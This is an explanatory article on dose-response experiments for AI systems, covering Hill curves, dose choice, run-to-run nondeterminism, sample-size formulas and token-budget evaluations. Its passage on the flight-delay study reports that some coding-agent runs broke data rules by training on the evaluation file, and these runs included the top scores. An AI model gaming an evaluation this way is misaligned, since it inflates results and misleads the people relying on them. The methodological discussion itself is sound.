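# Dose-response experiments on AI systems: measuring how behaviour changes with compute, tools and other interventions

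## What a dose-response curve is and how it applies to AI systems

A dose-response experiment applies an intervention to a system in several measured amounts and records how the system's behaviour changes from one amount to the next. The method comes from pharmacology, where the intervention is a drug, and researchers now use it to study AI systems. Suppose an AI agent solves 40% of a set of programming tasks when it may use one million tokens of text. That result alone doesn't show what share it would solve with ten million tokens, or with half its tools removed. To find out, researchers have to run the agent again at other amounts, and choose carefully which amounts to try and what to count.

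A language model is a program that takes a text and computes the probability of each possible next token, which is usually a short word or part of a longer one. The model writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating the computation. The sampling temperature controls how random the pick is. Near zero, the model almost always picks the most probable token, and at higher settings it picks less probable ones more often. Many recent models write out intermediate working before they answer, and the tokens of that working are called reasoning tokens. A tool call is output in a fixed format that triggers other software, such as a web search or a test of some code. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, making a tool call, receiving the result as new text and continuing until it finishes or hits a limit. The harness, sometimes called a scaffold, is the software around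 the model that shows it the tools, runs the calls and enforces the limits. A run, or trajectory, is one complete execution on one task.

The dose is the amount of the intervention the system gets, such as the number of tokens allowed or tools shown. The response is the behaviour the experimenter measures, usually as the share of runs in which it occurs. The dose-response curve shows the expected response at each dose while everything else stays fixed.

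A study also needs an endpoint, the exact rule for counting a response. "Solves the task" might mean that the agent's first submission passes the tests, or that any submission does before the tokens run out, and the same runs can yield different curves under the two rules. The endpoint must also cover broken output. *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?* (2026) pushed a model's internal activations towards gratitude, or towards a feeling of lacking control, at rising strengths. The measure of whether the push had worked moved steadily with strength, but at the top strength only 72% of the outputs in the gratitude condition, and 77% in the other, were still parseable. The last point on each curve therefore describes only the parseable outputs, and counting the broken ones as failures could have moved it.

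Pharmacologists often distinguish the dose they administer from the concentration they measure in the body or the dish, as *An Introduction to Terminology and Methodology of Chemical Synergy* explains. AI experiments need a similar distinction. If an agent is given a budget of ten million tokens but stops after two million, the budget is its assigned dose and the two million tokens it used are its realised dose.

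### Why two conditions are not enough

The simplest experiment compares the system with and without the intervention. This can show that the intervention has an effect, and in which direction, but not where along the range the change happens. A straight line, a sudden jump and a hump can all pass through the same two points, so the comparison cannot reveal a threshold below which nothing happens, a plateau above which more makes no difference, or a reversal. Drug regulators in the United States, the European Union and Japan made the same point about medicines decades ago in a guideline called ICH E4. FDA's *Dose-Response Information to Support Drug Registration* (1994), the American edition, states that a trial of one dose against placebo can test whether the drug differs from placebo but "cannot define the dose-response relationship".

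An AI experiment with five doses shows why it helps to test the middle of the range. In *Alignment Backfire* (2026), the dose was the share of aligned agents in a group of language-model agents (0, 20, 50, 80 or 100%), and the response was an index on which higher values meant more pathological group behaviour. As the share rose from 0 to 100%, the index rose from −0.52 to +1.00 in Japanese and fell from +1.27 to −1.22 in English. The two end conditions alone would have shown both directions, but not that about half of the Japanese rise came between 80% and 100%, after almost no change between 50% and 80%. The paper interprets the English curve as showing that the first aligned agents did the most good. The index did fall most in the first step, by 0.95, but it fell nearly as much in the last, by 0.83, so calling the curve "front-loaded" seems a bit strong.

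An on/off test can mislead when the dose-response curve changes direction, because the result depends on which strength the experimenter chooses as "on". *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports a case in which medium strengths of an intervention degraded performance and high strengths shifted the model into a new stable behaviour.

### The Hill curve

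Many dose-response curves rise and then level off, and one formula with four parameters describes a large family of them. It goes by the name of the Hill curve, or the Emax curve:

E(d) = E0 + (Emax − E0) × d^h / (ED50^h + d^h)

Here d is the dose and E(d) is the expected response. E0 is the response at dose zero, and Emax is the upper level that the curve approaches as the dose grows. ED50 is the dose at which the response is halfway between E0 and Emax. The exponent h sets the steepness. At h = 1, the response rises from the smallest doses. When h is large, the response stays close to E0 until the dose nears ED50 and then rises abruptly, which is the closest this formula comes to a threshold.

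Some papers use Emax for the rise above the baseline, E0, instead of the level at the top of the curve. *Hill Coefficient and the “Concentration-Effect” Relationship* (Noël, 2020) gives a version for drugs in which the effect starts from zero, so the two meanings coincide. They differ when E0 is above zero, as it often is for AI systems.

In an invented example, the dose is the number of tokens an agent may use for working before it must submit an answer. With no working it solves 10% of the tasks (E0), the upper level is 60% (Emax), ED50 is one million tokens and h is 1. At three million tokens, the fraction in the formula is 3 / (1 + 3) = 0.75, so the response is 10 + 50 × 0.75 = 47.5%. The table gives the response at other doses for this curve and a steeper version of it.

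| Tokens allowed | Tasks solved, h = 1 | Tasks solved, h = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 100,000 | 14.5% | 10.5% |
| 300,000 | 21.5% | 14.1% |
| 1 million | 35% | 35% |
| 3 million | 47.5% | 55% |
| 10 million | 55.5% | 59.5% |
| 30 million | 58.4% | 59.9% |

At ED50 the agent solves 35% of the tasks, not 50%. Under the h = 1 curve it reaches 50% only at four million tokens. "ED50" can mean either the dose that produces half of the maximum effect or the dose that produces a 50% response. The two are easy to confuse in AI studies, where the response is usually a percentage of runs, so a study has to state which it means.

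The agent that solves 40% at one million tokens could be on either of two more invented curves, both with h = 1 and both starting at 10%. The first climbs towards 70% with an ED50 of one million tokens, and the second climbs towards 43% with an ED50 of 100,000. Both pass through exactly 40% at one million tokens, but at ten million the first reaches about 65% and the second about 43%. An experimenter who has run only the zero dose and the one-million dose can't tell which curve the agent follows, and so can't tell whether the larger budget would add about 25 percentage points or about 3. A batch of runs at 100,000 tokens would separate the curves (15.5% against 26.5%), provided that the Hill shape holds.

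Such curves differ in two ways, which pharmacologists call potency and efficacy. Potency is how little of a drug it takes to produce an effect, and efficacy is how large the effect can get. Aronson (2019), in *When I Use a Word . . . A V Hill and concentration-effect curves*, illustrates both with R. P. Stephenson's experiments on a family of related salts that make guinea-pig intestine contract. The butyl salt needs lower concentrations than the ethyl salt but has the same maximum, while the heptyl salt never reaches that maximum at any concentration. With the decyl salt, contraction increases up to a point and then declines as the concentration rises further. A Hill curve cannot change direction, whatever values its four parameters take, so anyone who fits one to such data is assuming that this decline does not occur.

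### Choosing the doses

Experimenters usually space doses by a constant factor (1, 3, 10, 30) rather than a constant step (1, 2, 3, 4). On the invented h = 1 curve, going from one to two million tokens adds about 8 percentage points and going from ten to eleven million adds 0.4, so equal steps up to thirty million would put most of the runs on the plateau. The range also has to be wide, because going from 10% to 90% of the full effect at h = 1 takes an 81-fold increase in dose, which Noël rounds to a hundredfold. At h = 2, a ninefold increase is enough.

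The h = 1 curve, a hyperbola on a linear dose axis, becomes S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of the dose. According to Aronson, the pharmacologist A. J. Clark was the first to observe this, and also that the curve is close to a straight line between 20% and 80% of the maximum. A logarithmic axis has no zero, so a study has to include the zero dose separately. As an example of a wide dose range in AI, *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) tested eleven strengths of an intervention on a model's activations, from 0.4 to 100, spaced more closely at the low end.

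The FDA guideline calls for at least two doses besides placebo and recommends more. If the experimenter already knows that the curve is a Hill curve with h = 1, three doses can be enough in principle. Aletti, Flournoy and colleagues (2025), in *Maximum likelihood estimation under the Emax model*, give the most informative three as the lowest, the highest and one in between. For the invented agent with a top dose of ten million tokens, the middle dose is about 830,000 tokens. However, data from only three doses can fit this curve without seriously testing whether its shape is right. For some data no best-fitting curve exists at all, a problem covered in the later section on estimating curves.

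For interventions inside AI models, Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion E2 — Graded Response* requires at least seven strengths, with a visible threshold and plateau and an effect that grows steadily in between. Requiring seven doses is sensible, but the required shape is harder to defend as a test of whether an effect is real. A Hill curve with h = 1 has no threshold, and Stephenson's decyl salt had a real effect that rose and then fell.

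### From drug trials to AI experiments

Archibald Vivian Hill presented the Hill equation in January 1910, more than eighty years before the ICH E4 guideline, to describe how oxygen binds to haemoglobin. He had trained in mathematics before turning to physiology, and had first fitted equations to the contraction of frog muscle at different concentrations of nicotine, as *A. V. Hill’s photograph album* (Physiology News, 2010) recounts. Myoglobin, the oxygen carrier in muscle, follows a plain hyperbola, but haemoglobin gives a curve that is S-shaped even on an ordinary scale, which Hill described with an exponent. He guessed that the S-shape arose because haemoglobin molecules clump together. That explanation was later dropped, but the equation is still used. Stefan and Le Novère (2013), in *Cooperative Binding*, call it phenomenological, meaning that it describes the curve without relying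 on any account of how binding works. It can therefore be applied to AI systems, but for the same reason a fitted h of 2 reveals nothing about what goes on inside a model.

ICH E4 describes four trial designs for measuring dose response. In a parallel trial, researchers randomly assign each patient to one of several fixed doses, and comparing the groups gives the average curve. In a crossover trial, each patient takes several doses in random order, which also gives individual curves, but traces of one dose may carry over into the next period. In forced titration, all patients move through the same series of rising doses, so it is hard to separate the effect of a higher dose from the effect of more time on the drug. In optional titration, a patient's dose rises only until a response appears. Patients who respond poorly therefore end up on the top dose, and a crude plot of response against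 dose bends downwards in what the FDA guideline calls a misleading inverted U.

Researchers who study agents can run into that last problem without planning any titration, if they plot success against the tokens each run actually used. Agents often finish easy tasks early and use the whole budget on hard ones, so the longest runs may fail most often even if every extra token helps. Researchers can avoid this by assigning budgets at random, or by running every task at every budget, and then comparing results by assigned dose.

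Experiments on AI systems can use the same design as drug trials, with random assignment, a zero dose and several intermediate doses. The advice to measure both wanted and unwanted effects at each dose also applies. Thiazide diuretics for high blood pressure went on the market at doses well into the plateau of the curve, where patients got more metabolic disturbance but no more benefit. An agent's token budget can also be on a plateau, where a larger budget costs more without improving results.

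In other respects AI experiments are easier. An experimenter can restart a model from the same text and files as often as the budget allows, which is impossible with a patient. This makes crossover the natural design, and there is no carry-over as long as the harness wipes files and memory between runs. Repeats are also cheap compared with those in a clinical trial.

AI experiments usually lack a clear population to sample from. Trial patients are an imperfect sample of the people with a disease, but it is hard to say what population a hundred programming puzzles represent. Somebody chose them, often because a computer can check the answers. More runs reduce the uncertainty about those hundred puzzles but don't show how the curve would look on other work. The average can also hide the shape of the individual curves, as the guideline warns about patients. If each task switches from never solved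 to always solved at its own token count, and those counts are scattered between 100,000 and ten million, the average rises gradually even though no single task's curve does.

Tools are also hard to measure as a dose because, unlike milligrams of a drug, they aren't interchangeable. A code runner and a calendar do different jobs, so removing half the tools can be a mild dose or a severe one, depending on which half is removed. An experimenter can repeat the test several times, choosing a new random half to remove each time, and report the spread of the results as well as the average.

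Three questions apply to every experiment in the sections that follow. The first is what shape the curve has, and whether the experiment tested enough doses over a wide enough range to show it. The second is whether the curve returns when someone repeats the experiment. On some curves, neighbouring doses give very different responses every time, and that is a finding, but a bump that vanishes on repetition is not. The third is whether the change is larger than the variation between identical runs. On 40 tasks, the invented agent's gain from 35% to 47.5% amounts to five tasks, and if every run succeeds or fails independently, chance alone typically shifts the difference between two such batches by four or five.

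## Repeated runs with nothing changed

*CausalOdyssey* (Chen, 2026) describes a system that ranks possible diagnoses for patients with rare diseases. It runs four agents in sequence, all using the language model Gemma 4 26B. The first agent sets the ranking. The other three run afterwards, so they can't alter it. They check the top diagnosis, suggest a follow-up test and write a summary. Chen removed these three one at a time and reran the system on 624 patients, once with a shortlist of 10 candidate diseases and once with a shortlist of 30. The share of patients whose correct diagnosis ranked first still changed in all six reruns, by between −1.76 and +2.40 percentage points.

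This amounts to an accidental placebo, an intervention that cannot work but is tested in the same way as one that might. The results changed because the first agent samples at a temperature of 0.3 and so scored the candidates somewhat differently each time. In one rerun, 57 patients changed between a right and a wrong top diagnosis, and the first agent's scores had changed for all 57. The net loss was only 11 patients, because 34 went from right to wrong and 23 from wrong to right.

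The +2.40 points came from removing the agent that writes the summary. The p-value was 0.063, so chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 6% of the time. With six independent comparisons, the chance that at least one looks that good is about one in three (1 − 0.937^6 = 0.32), so this result is weaker evidence that summaries hurt diagnosis than it would be from a single comparison. Chen's six aren't fully independent, because the three at each shortlist length share a single run of the full system. With the shorter shortlist, that run and its three reruns are four runs of the same ranking procedure, and their accuracies range from 35.1% to 38.8%.

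An experimenter can also deliberately run the zero dose twice and compare the two batches as if they were different doses. Companies that test changes to websites call this an A/A test. It measures the stochastic floor, the rate at which two runs differ on the endpoint when nothing has changed between them.

### How often identical runs disagree

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, compared the effect of changing a coding agent's harness with the effect of rerunning the agent unchanged. They ran seven models in three harnesses (Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode) on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues with automatic tests, and reran many of the combinations unchanged. On the 45 hardest tasks, a rerun typically flipped 13% of the outcomes between pass and fail, and so did swapping the harness.

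A harness can affect results even if switching harnesses causes only as many flips as rerunning the same one. Flips from reruns should go up and down about equally often, while a real effect makes one direction more common. Liu and Han found a few cases of this. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode solved 27 of the 45 tasks in both of its runs, while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20. With Qwen3.8-27B, on a larger set of easier tasks, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses. An output limit was cutting off some of that model's responses, and OpenCode doesn't continue a response that has been cut off.

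Other kinds of agent show similar instability. *GUI-HARVEST* (2026) tested six combinations of model and harness on 361 desktop tasks, three times each. Depending on the model, between 11.8% and 20.4% of the tasks succeeded in some runs and failed in others. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (Khurana, 2026) ran 100 database questions three times with each of three models, at temperature zero. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68, 70 and 70 (a standard deviation of 1.2 points), DeepSeek-3.2 solved 60, 60 and 64 (2.3 points), and GPT-4o solved 56, 51 and 50 (3.2 points).

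Three runs have more chances to disagree than two. If a task succeeds with probability p, two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), while three runs do not all agree with probability 3p(1 − p). Multiplying a three-run figure by two-thirds therefore makes it comparable with a two-run figure, as in the table.

| Study | Tasks | Share of tasks on which two identical runs disagree |
|---|---|---|
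| Chen | 624 patients | 9% (one pair of runs) |
| Liu and Han | 45 hard coding tasks | 13% (median) |
| *GUI-HARVEST* | 361 desktop tasks | 8–14%, depending on the model |
| Khurana | 100 database questions | 5–15%, depending on the model |

The flip rate determines how much noise a score has. If a share f of n tasks flips, and each flip is as likely to go up as down, the difference between the scores of two runs has a standard deviation of √(f/n). This is 1.2 points for Chen's 624 patients, so the +2.40 difference was two standard deviations from zero. It is 5.4 points for Liu and Han's 45 tasks, and they calculate that a comparison on those tasks would detect a true difference of a dozen points only about half the time. Khurana reports that letting the system revise its code raised DeepSeek-3.2 from 59% to 61% on the database questions, but this gain is smaller than the model's standard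 deviation between runs.

The invented agent in the previous section gained five tasks out of 40 when its budget went from one to three million tokens. Suppose it ran the same 40 tasks at both budgets and its floor is 13%. Chance alone would typically shift the difference between the two scores by 2.3 tasks, so the gain is suggestive, and a second batch of runs would be worth the money.

How much identical runs differ depends heavily on what is measured. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, April 2026) ran 19 office-type tasks ten times each at temperature 1.0 on six models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B. The simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input, so any variation came from the models. On a scale where 1 means identical, the sequences of tools used in two runs had an average similarity of 0.87, and the arguments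 passed to those tools had an average overlap of 0.69. The final answers matched word for word less than 5% of the time. An experimenter who counts any change in the text as a response will therefore find one in nearly every pair of runs, even at the same dose.

The gap between 0.87 and 0.69 needs careful interpretation because Yagubyan's measure for arguments also picks up some of the variation in tools. It drops to zero at any step where two runs call different tools. Differences in tools were more strongly related to success than differences in arguments. Where tool sequences were most alike from run to run, 90.2% of the runs were correct, compared with 61.2% where they were less alike. Overlap in arguments had no clear relation to correctness, presumably because many differences were harmless, such as two phrasings of the same search.

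An experimenter should also measure the floor at more than one dose. Two runs of a task that succeeds half the time will have different outcomes in half of all pairs, compared with fewer than 10% of pairs for a task that succeeds 95% of the time. A dose that moves tasks from almost certain failure to occasional success therefore adds noise along with successes. The floor also varies between models. *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark in which agents keep modifying a web application, reports standard deviations in the overall grade over three full runs of 0.004 for Claude Fable 5 and about 0.025 for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. Three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, but a sixfold gap is a good reason to measure each model's floor separately. When a model repeatedly reads its own output (discussed in a later section), the floor can reach 35%.

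Answers that barely vary between repeated runs can still be wrong. In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 a table of gene statistics and asked each model ten times to pick out the genes that met a stated criterion. The answers hardly varied between runs. On one borderline ranking task, each model gave the same list every time, but only Gemini's list matched the reference, and Claude's shared no genes with it. Gemini was equally consistent under each of two prompts that differed slightly in emphasis, but the two resulting lists barely overlapped. Rerunning the same prompt can't reveal this sensitivity to wording, so a later section uses changes of wording as a separate control.

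### Where the variation comes from

Sampling is the obvious source of this variation, but setting the temperature to zero may not reduce it and can weaken the agent. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, February 2026) tested three open-weight models (Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2) in two harnesses on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Each combination attempted the benchmark ten times at the usual temperature and ten times at zero, for 60,000 runs in all. The best and worst of ten identical attempts differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 points. Temperature zero didn't reduce the spread, and for some combinations the spread grew. In one harness, it also lowered the share of tasks DeepSWE-preview solved from 31.4% to 20.4%.

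Repeated runs diverge early. In that harness, two runs of DeepSWE-preview typically first differed at the fifth token at the usual temperature, and at the 56th at temperature zero. Bjarnason and colleagues traced one pair of runs in which Qwen3-32B had to modify part of Django, a toolkit for building websites. Both runs were at temperature zero, and their first 93 tokens were the same. Then the model planned to "search for" a piece of code in one run and to "check" the source in the other. In the first run, it went straight to a single file and put its change in the wrong place. In the second, it searched a whole directory, found the right place and solved the task.

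Even if the model always takes the most probable token, repeated runs can differ because rounding changes the probabilities. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds back to 1000, and adding another 4 again leaves 1000. Adding the two fours first gives 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010. When two candidate tokens are almost equally probable, such a difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards depends on that token.

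The order of the additions changes because a server processes requests from many users together in a batch. The size of the batch determines how the software splits up its sums, so the same request can give different output depending on how busy the server is (LMSYS, *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, 2025). This analysis comes from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab. They name the varying load as the main reason nearly all hosted models are nondeterministic, and add that servers without graphics processors have the same problem (quoted in Willison, 2025). When they sampled 1,000 answers to one question from a Qwen3 model at temperature zero, they got 80 different texts, all identical for the first 102 tokens. Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that changing the batch size and the number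 and type of graphics processors moved one small reasoning model's benchmark accuracy by up to 9 percentage points, also at temperature zero.

Thinking Machines Lab also published a remedy, a set of routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. LMSYS built on it for SGLang, a widely used program for serving models. Researchers who run their own models can therefore get exactly repeatable output, which helps with debugging but can make a dose-response curve misleading. Each dose changes the input slightly, for instance by stating a different token limit in the prompt, and that can send the agent down a different path, as "search" and "check" did. With deterministic software, the resulting bumps in the curve recur exactly on every repetition. The curve then looks chaotic, with neighbouring doses giving reproducibly different responses, when the experimenter has only repeated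 the same random draw at each dose. Running each dose with several sampling seeds, or several irrelevant variations of the prompt, will show whether the dose causes the bumps.

The environment adds variation that no model setting can remove. *GUI-HARVEST* compared the first screenshots of desktop tasks after clean resets and found that they already differed because clocks, notifications and web content had changed. During a task, a slow-loading window can make the same click land on something else. Simulated tools like Yagubyan's avoid this variation but are somewhat less realistic.

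Hosted models can also change during a study. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran six pairings of coding agent and model 52 times each on a single task, improving a program that predicts flight delays. They fixed the version of every agent and the name of every model, but a host can change the build, load or routing behind a model's name at any time, and they had no record of which build had answered. When they later added a larger model, they checked for drift by comparing the first and second halves of its runs, and the averages agreed to four decimal places. In a dose-response study, if an experimenter runs all the small budgets on Monday and all the large ones on Thursday, an update on Wednesday will look like an effect of the budget. Running the doses in shuffled order is a simple protection against this.

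Graders can also be noisy, and grading the same stored outputs twice measures that noise. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka reran delivered programs from scratch and got the same score to within about 0.0002, while different runs of one pairing had a typical standard deviation of 0.0107. A language model grader is unlikely to be as consistent as those reruns.

The last source of variation is the choice of tasks, such as the hundred programming puzzles in the previous section. Rerunning the same tasks doesn't reveal it.

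### New training seeds

Some doses are applied in training, such as the size of the model or the share of a certain kind of data. Running the finished model again repeats only the last step of such an experiment. A true rerun requires training a new model with a new random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and the order of the training data. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka cite work by Dodge and colleagues (2020), who fine-tuned one pretrained model 2,100 times, varying only the seed, and got substantially different results.

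Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, studied abilities that seem to appear suddenly once models pass a certain size. They trained models from many random seeds and found that on some tasks the results fall into two groups, seeds that acquire the ability and seeds that don't. As models grow, the probability that a seed acquires the ability rises gradually. But a researcher who trains only one model at each size will see a jump at whatever size a seed first happens to acquire it. The two groups also appeared on continuous measures of performance, so a pass mark in the scoring can't explain them.

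In an invented example, successful seeds score about 95% and the others about 5%. At one model size 20% of seeds succeed, and at a larger size 80% do. The average over seeds rises from 23% to 77% and the median from 5% to 95%, while a comparison of one seed at each size may show a large rise, no change or a fall. No trained model scores near either average. Fitting a Hill curve to one seed per size could produce a very large exponent h, which the researcher might take as evidence of a threshold, although size changes only the proportion of seeds that succeed.

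When repeated runs split into a group that succeeds and a group that fails, the usual three or five seeds often won't reveal the split. If the two groups are equally common, three seeds all land in the same group a quarter of the time, and five seeds do so about once in 16. A mean with an error bar hides the split even when it appears in the data. It is better to plot each seed as its own point and report the share of successful seeds at each dose alongside the average.

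### How many runs and how many tasks

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) brought together the statistics for experiments of this kind, and Liu and Han, Bjarnason and colleagues, and Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka all cite it. Miller treats the questions in a benchmark as a sample from a much larger population of possible questions. A score therefore has a standard error, which is the typical distance between the score on this sample and the score on the whole population. The paper recommends reporting that error, correcting it when questions come in related groups, comparing models question by question, and calculating in advance how many questions a study needs. It also advises against lowering the temperature to reduce the variance, and the fall in DeepSWE-preview's success rate at temperature zero illustrates why.

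Suppose that an agent breaks a rule in 10% of runs at dose zero, and an experimenter wants to notice if a higher dose raises this to 15%. The usual standard is 80% power, meaning that the experiment would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. The number of independent runs needed at each dose is

n = 7.85 × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²

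where p1 and p2 are the two rates and 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², from the normal distribution. Here it gives 7.85 × 0.2175 / 0.0025, or about 680 runs per dose. A rise from 10% to 30% would take only about 60. The required number grows with the inverse square of the difference, so halving the difference roughly quadruples the runs.

The formula assumes independent runs, but runs of the same task are correlated because some tasks are easy and others are nearly impossible. The within-task correlation, ρ, measures how similar the outcomes of those runs are. It is 0 if the task makes no difference to the outcome and 1 if every run of a task ends the same way. K runs on each of n tasks give as much information as nK / (1 + (K − 1)ρ) independent runs. For example, five runs on each of 100 tasks with ρ = 0.4 are equivalent to 500 / 2.6, or about 192, independent runs.

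| Tasks | Runs per task | Total runs | Worth in independent runs (ρ = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 192 |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 233 |
| 100 | unlimited | unlimited | 250 |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 500 |

A correlation of 0.4 is, if anything, low for coding agents, according to a rough estimate from Bjarnason and colleagues' figures. In one harness, DeepSWE-preview solved an average of 34.4% of the 500 tasks. Five hundred independent runs at that rate would give a score with a standard deviation of 2.1 points, but the standard deviation of the ten observed scores was 1.5, because tasks that the agent always or never solves don't contribute to the variation between runs. The ratio of the variances, 1.5² / 2.1², is about 0.5, and subtracting it from 1 gives a correlation (ρ) of about 0.5. The same calculation for Devstral-2 in the other harness gives about 0.7. At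 that value, the 500 runs on 100 tasks provide only as much information as about 130 independent runs.

Using the same tasks at every dose recovers much of the lost precision. If each dose has its own sample of tasks, one sample may be easier than another. With shared tasks, the experimenter can subtract the results task by task, so the difficulty common to both doses cancels. Suppose the agent solves about half of its 100 tasks, with five runs per task at each dose and ρ = 0.4. The standard error of the difference between two doses is 5.1 points with separate tasks and 2.4 points with shared ones. The smallest difference detectable with 80% power falls from about 14 points to about 7.

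More runs per task still can't replace more tasks, because a dose may help on some tasks and not on others. If the true effect varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error in the shared design is 3.2 points, and even unlimited runs on the same 100 tasks would not bring it below 2.0. With 5,000 runs per dose, the standard error is 2.1 points if the runs are spread over 100 tasks and 1.2 points if they are spread over 500. Extra runs on the same 100 tasks do measure more precisely how the dose affects those tasks, but studies often report that effect as if it held for coding in general.

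It seems that one run per task and dose can be enough when the tasks run independently of each other. The randomness of the runs then shows up as scatter across tasks, which a paired test takes into account. Khurana's data fit this view, though three runs make for a weak check. The flips on individual tasks would by themselves make GPT-4o's total vary with a standard deviation of about 2.6 points, and the actual figure was 3.2. The two numbers are 2.7 and 2.3 for DeepSeek-3.2, and 1.5 and 1.2 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some people doubt that one run can ever be enough, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that a statistical test on two single runs of a benchmark described those runs correctly but couldn't establish that the methods differed. This objection does hold when something affects a whole run at once, such as an overloaded server or an update to the model, because with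 a single run at each dose nobody can tell such a disturbance from an effect of the dose.

Studies after Miller applied these methods to agents. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka approximate the runs needed in each arm as 16 × sd² / gap², where sd is the standard deviation between runs and gap is the difference to detect. The 16 is twice 7.85, rounded up. Bjarnason and colleagues' table of required runs fits the same rule. With their median standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a gain of 2 points takes nine full passes through the benchmark for each agent, and detecting a gain of 1 point takes 36. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, nine passes are 4,500 task runs per agent, and the result applies only to those 500 tasks.

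Comparisons based on a few runs are often wrong. In the flight-delay experiment, the standard deviation within a typical pairing (0.0107) was larger than the gap between the best and worst of the six average scores (0.0095). When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka drew three runs from each of two pairings on the same model, the weaker pairing came out ahead 28 to 44% of the time. Even a well-established difference can be reversed in a small sample. Their larger model beat the smaller one by more than seven standard errors over about 300 runs, but with one run of each, the smaller model came out ahead 28% of the time.

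The spread depends on the endpoint. Ten of the 312 runs in the main part of that experiment broke the rules on data, for example by training on the evaluation file, and these ten included the seven highest scores. Counting them raises the typical standard deviation from 0.0107 to 0.0133. By the formula above, detecting the same gap then takes about 50% more runs.

If an agent never shows a behaviour in 100 independent runs, the true rate may still be close to 3%, because an agent with that rate would get through 100 runs without it about 5% of the time (0.97^100 = 0.048). In general, zero events in n independent runs give a 95% upper bound of roughly 3/n, so getting the bound below 1% takes about 300 runs without the behaviour. The bound is higher when runs are clustered. If 100 runs consist of 20 scenarios with five runs each, and the correlation between runs of the same scenario is ρ =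 0.4, they give about as much information as 38 independent runs, and the bound rises to around 8%.

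## Larger token budgets for agents

An agent that runs out of tokens gets the same score as an agent that can't do the task at all. To tell the two apart, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave agents far more tokens than published tests usually allow. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) plots performance against tokens, based on how many tokens each run had used when it first reached its best score.

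The researchers tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 from Anthropic, and GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from OpenAI. The models attempted 86 TerminalBench tasks, which an agent does by typing commands into a computer, and 100 SWE-Bench Pro problems from real software projects. They also attempted 12 advanced mathematics problems from FrontierMath, 100 expert questions from Humanity's Last Exam and 100 hard medical conversations from HealthBench. Agents could run code on the first three benchmarks but could only write answers on the other two. Each model attempted every task five times under each of two feedback conditions, for almost 24,000 runs, with caps of 5 to 30 million tokens per run.

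McFadyen and colleagues added older AISI data on hacking. Ten models had attempted 71 short tasks with a cap of 50 million tokens, and five had attempted The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, with a cap of 100 million.

The caps count the tokens the model reads as well as those it writes. An agent usually rereads its history at every step, so with a history of 100,000 tokens it uses ten million tokens in about a hundred steps, even if it writes very little.

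Three features of the harness let agents use such budgets. The first is context compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when the history passed 130,000 tokens, the harness replaced the earlier part with a summary the model wrote. Details the summary leaves out are lost, but the run can continue for millions of tokens.

Agents could also submit up to 999 answers per run. After each answer, the agent received a prompt to refine it or try a substantially different approach. A second language model ended the run if three or more answers in a row were essentially the same.

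The third feature, oracle feedback, applied in only one of the two conditions. The harness reported whether each answer was correct (or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned) and ended the run at the first fully correct one. In the other condition, the agent saw "Your answer has been saved" after every answer. Oracle feedback is realistic when a programmer can test the code, but much less so when nobody else at hand can answer an expert question.

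### One long run, every smaller budget

The obvious way to test five budgets is to run five batches. McFadyen and colleagues needed only the long runs. For run i, let s_i be the best score that any of its submissions gets, and let k_i be the number of tokens used when the run first attains that score. The curve for the run is

S_i(t) = s_i × 1(k_i ≤ t)

where 1(…) equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't. A run that first submits a correct answer after 1.2 million tokens therefore counts as 0 at every smaller budget and as 1 from there on. The curve for a benchmark is the average of S_i(t) over its runs.

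Suppose five runs each have a cap of ten million tokens. Four of them first succeed at 0.4, 1.2, 1.5 and 6 million tokens, and the fifth never does. The curve is then at 20% for a budget of one million tokens, 60% for both two million and five million, and 80% for ten million.

Runs at the largest budget also provide the results for smaller budgets, so the smaller budgets need no runs of their own. Because every point on the curve comes from the same runs, results at neighbouring budgets can't differ by chance as they would between separate batches. A smooth curve is therefore no evidence that a repeat of the experiment would produce the same curve. Testing that requires a new set of long runs.

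The curve also can't fall, because each S_i(t) can change only once, and only upwards. If an agent submits the right answer at one million tokens and replaces it with a wrong one at three million, the run still counts as a success at ten million. This method therefore could not have shown that a larger budget made agents less accurate, although longer reasoning can lower accuracy, as the next section describes.

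### Whether a small budget is a long run cut short

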